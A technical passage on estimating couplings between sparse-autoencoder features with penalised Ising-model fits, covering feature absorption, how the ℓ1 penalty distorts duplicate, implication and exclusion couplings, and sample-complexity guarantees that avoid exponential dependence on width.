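An implication also need not reflect a shared meaning. In one of these SAEs, most of the interpretable, less frequent features fired only when a certain dense feature did, and that feature was active on 20% of tokens and had no evident meaning. Chance can't explain this for any feature with more than a few activations, but the gating might, because training tends to give more children to parents that are often active.

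In another case, a feature for words such as "today" and "morning" was active, at very low values, whenever a feature for political words such as "Republican" was. Binarising at zero turns these faint activations into an infinite coupling, which a slightly higher cutoff might remove.

The idealised absorption model of Suvorikova and colleagues suggests a way to tell absorption from real exclusion with two SAEs. Their method matches the features of one SAE to those of the other, dividing each feature's activation energy (its mean squared value) among its counterparts. If a specific feature in the second SAE has absorbed part of a general one, the specific feature receives a corresponding share of the general feature's energy. This result holds when the comparison includes only the features involved. In a full dictionary all features compete for matches, so the energy shares can suggest absorption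 but not establish it.

### What a penalised fit returns

An ℓ1 penalty keeps infinite couplings finite, and the value that comes out depends mostly on the penalty. For two features that are independent of the rest, penalised pseudolikelihood has a simple solution. It moves a probability of λ/4 into or out of each of the four joint states, in the direction of independence, and then applies the formula for J above. If the correlation is too weak to allow this shift, the coupling is zero. For duplicates,

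J = ¼ ln[ (r − λ/4)(1 − r − λ/4) / (λ/4)² ],

so the estimate grows without limit as λ shrinks.

The recommended formula for λ gives 0.001 for a million tokens and 0.00004 for 500 million. Its factor of 0.2 comes from tests on models without fields, where every unit is active half the time. For rare features, it is fairer to multiply λ by the standard deviations of the two units, which keeps it in proportion to the noise in the slope. This makes the penalty 128 times smaller for two average features. The table shows the couplings estimated with each choice of λ when the sample frequencies match the true ones. All features fire on 1/512 of tokens, except the specific feature in the second row, which fires on 1/5,120.

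| Relation | Same λ, 1 million | Same λ, 500 million | Scaled λ, 1 million | Scaled λ, 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Implication | 0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Mutual exclusion | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Every true coupling in this table is infinite. The unscaled fit, which uses the same λ for all pairs, misses mutual exclusion even at 500 million tokens, where the features would have fired together 1,900 times by chance but never did. It would need about 4 billion tokens to detect the coupling. At 10,000 tokens, it returns zero even for exact duplicates.

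This matters for the pipeline of Bhalla and colleagues, which relies on strong negative couplings to find shattered groups. In the table, exclusion always gives the weakest coupling and duplication the strongest. The pipeline's criterion for choosing the penalty also depends on the number of samples, so the same exact relation can get a different strength when there are more samples. Comparing strengths between two fits makes little sense unless the penalties, sample sizes and feature frequencies are similar.

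Reporting the counts for such pairs is more informative. If two features never fire together when chance predicts 1,900 joint activations, their coupling is below about −1.6 at 95% confidence, but the data set no upper limit on its magnitude. Duplicates are best merged before the fit, which could otherwise assign a third feature's coupling to either duplicate or split it between them.

### Guarantees that do not depend exponentially on width

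Several theorems replace the width with a quantity closer to the typical influence on a unit. In *Learning the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model Even at Low Temperature*, Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2024) trace the exponential factor in the Sparsitron's guarantee to the two steps of its proof that use the width. Both steps assume the worst case, even if the states that produce it almost never occur.

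*A Unified Approach to Learning Ising Models* avoids this by considering only typical samples. Suppose the net influence on each unit is at most C in absolute value in three quarters of samples, and no single coupling exceeds C. Then for any two units, both influences are within this bound in at least half of the samples, so the argument works with e^(O(C)) in place of e^(O(γ)). The difference can be large, as in the synthetic retinal networks described earlier, where the width far exceeded the typical variation in influence.

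Chandrasekaran and Klivans apply the idea to the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, in which every pair of units has a random coupling with standard deviation β/√p. With 32,768 units and β = 1, the width is about 144, not counting fields. They prove that the Sparsitron nevertheless recovers the parameters from a number of samples polynomial in p, for β up to about √(log p). Earlier proofs covered β only up to 1, where the model enters its low-temperature phase.

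Their paper also covers higher-order couplings. It calls a model of order t "C-smooth" if, in at least 7/8 of samples, changing any t or fewer units changes the log-probability by at most C. For such models, the number of samples needed to recover the graph grows as

γ² e^(O(C)) log(p)/α⁴,

with a further factor exponential in t, and the running time still grows as pᵗ. The width appears only as a square. The couplings need not be random for this theorem. Chandrasekaran and Klivans use randomness only to show that certain families of models are smooth.

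SAE features fit these conditions in one respect. Smoothness copes well with many weak couplings, such as those from shared topics.

It doesn't remove the problem of rare activation. Turning on three independent features of average frequency lowers the log-probability by about 19, so C must be at least that large at order three. If the sample bound grew as e^C, the factor would be about 130 million, which would be reasonable because three such features activate together by chance about once in that many tokens. But the exponent in the proof is about 20C, which gives a factor above 10¹⁶⁰. For random pairwise models whose fields have a mean of size μ, Chandrasekaran and Klivans likewise give a bound exponential in μ.

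Smoothness fails when relations between features are exact. In most samples, a specific feature and the general one it implies are both inactive, and turning on only the specific one produces an impossible state. Turning on two mutually exclusive features does too. C is then infinite, as is the width.

More recent work has not solved these problems. The result of Daskalakis and colleagues applies only to models whose coupling eigenvalues differ by less than 1. One coupling of strength J separates the eigenvalues by at least 2J, so the result excludes any model with even one coupling of 0.5 or more. The constant in the result also grows steeply as the difference approaches 1, with a factor of the form exp(1/a²) when the eigenvalues differ by less than 1 − a. At a difference of 0.8, this factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰.

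Their more general condition is that a process which redraws one unit at a time converges quickly. This covers the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model up to β ≈ 0.295, where about p⁴/ε² samples are enough to learn the whole distribution to within ε. Duplicates violate the condition because neither can change without the other. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) also replaces bounded width with a limit on the spread of eigenvalues, in this case those of every submatrix of the couplings. Its theorem is for pairwise models and establishes a decay property used in learning, not the recovery of couplings. The 2026 analysis of interaction screening by Jayakumar and colleagues still depends on the width.

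Rare features need an analysis that treats the field separately from the couplings, and none of these results provides one. The calculation for independent features suggests that rarity alone should multiply the number of samples needed for pairs by about 1/r², but it remains to be proved that this still holds with realistic couplings.

Until then, an analyst can measure the typical influence directly by merging duplicates, setting aside exact relations, and using the fitted model to compute the net influence for each feature on every held-out token. For a rare feature, this will usually be near −3 or below, and the useful quantity is how far it moves from that baseline. Movements of 1 or 2 on most tokens would put the feature close to the easy case of independent features. Movements of 5 or more suggest a near-deterministic relation, for which the raw joint counts are more reliable than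 the fitted coupling.
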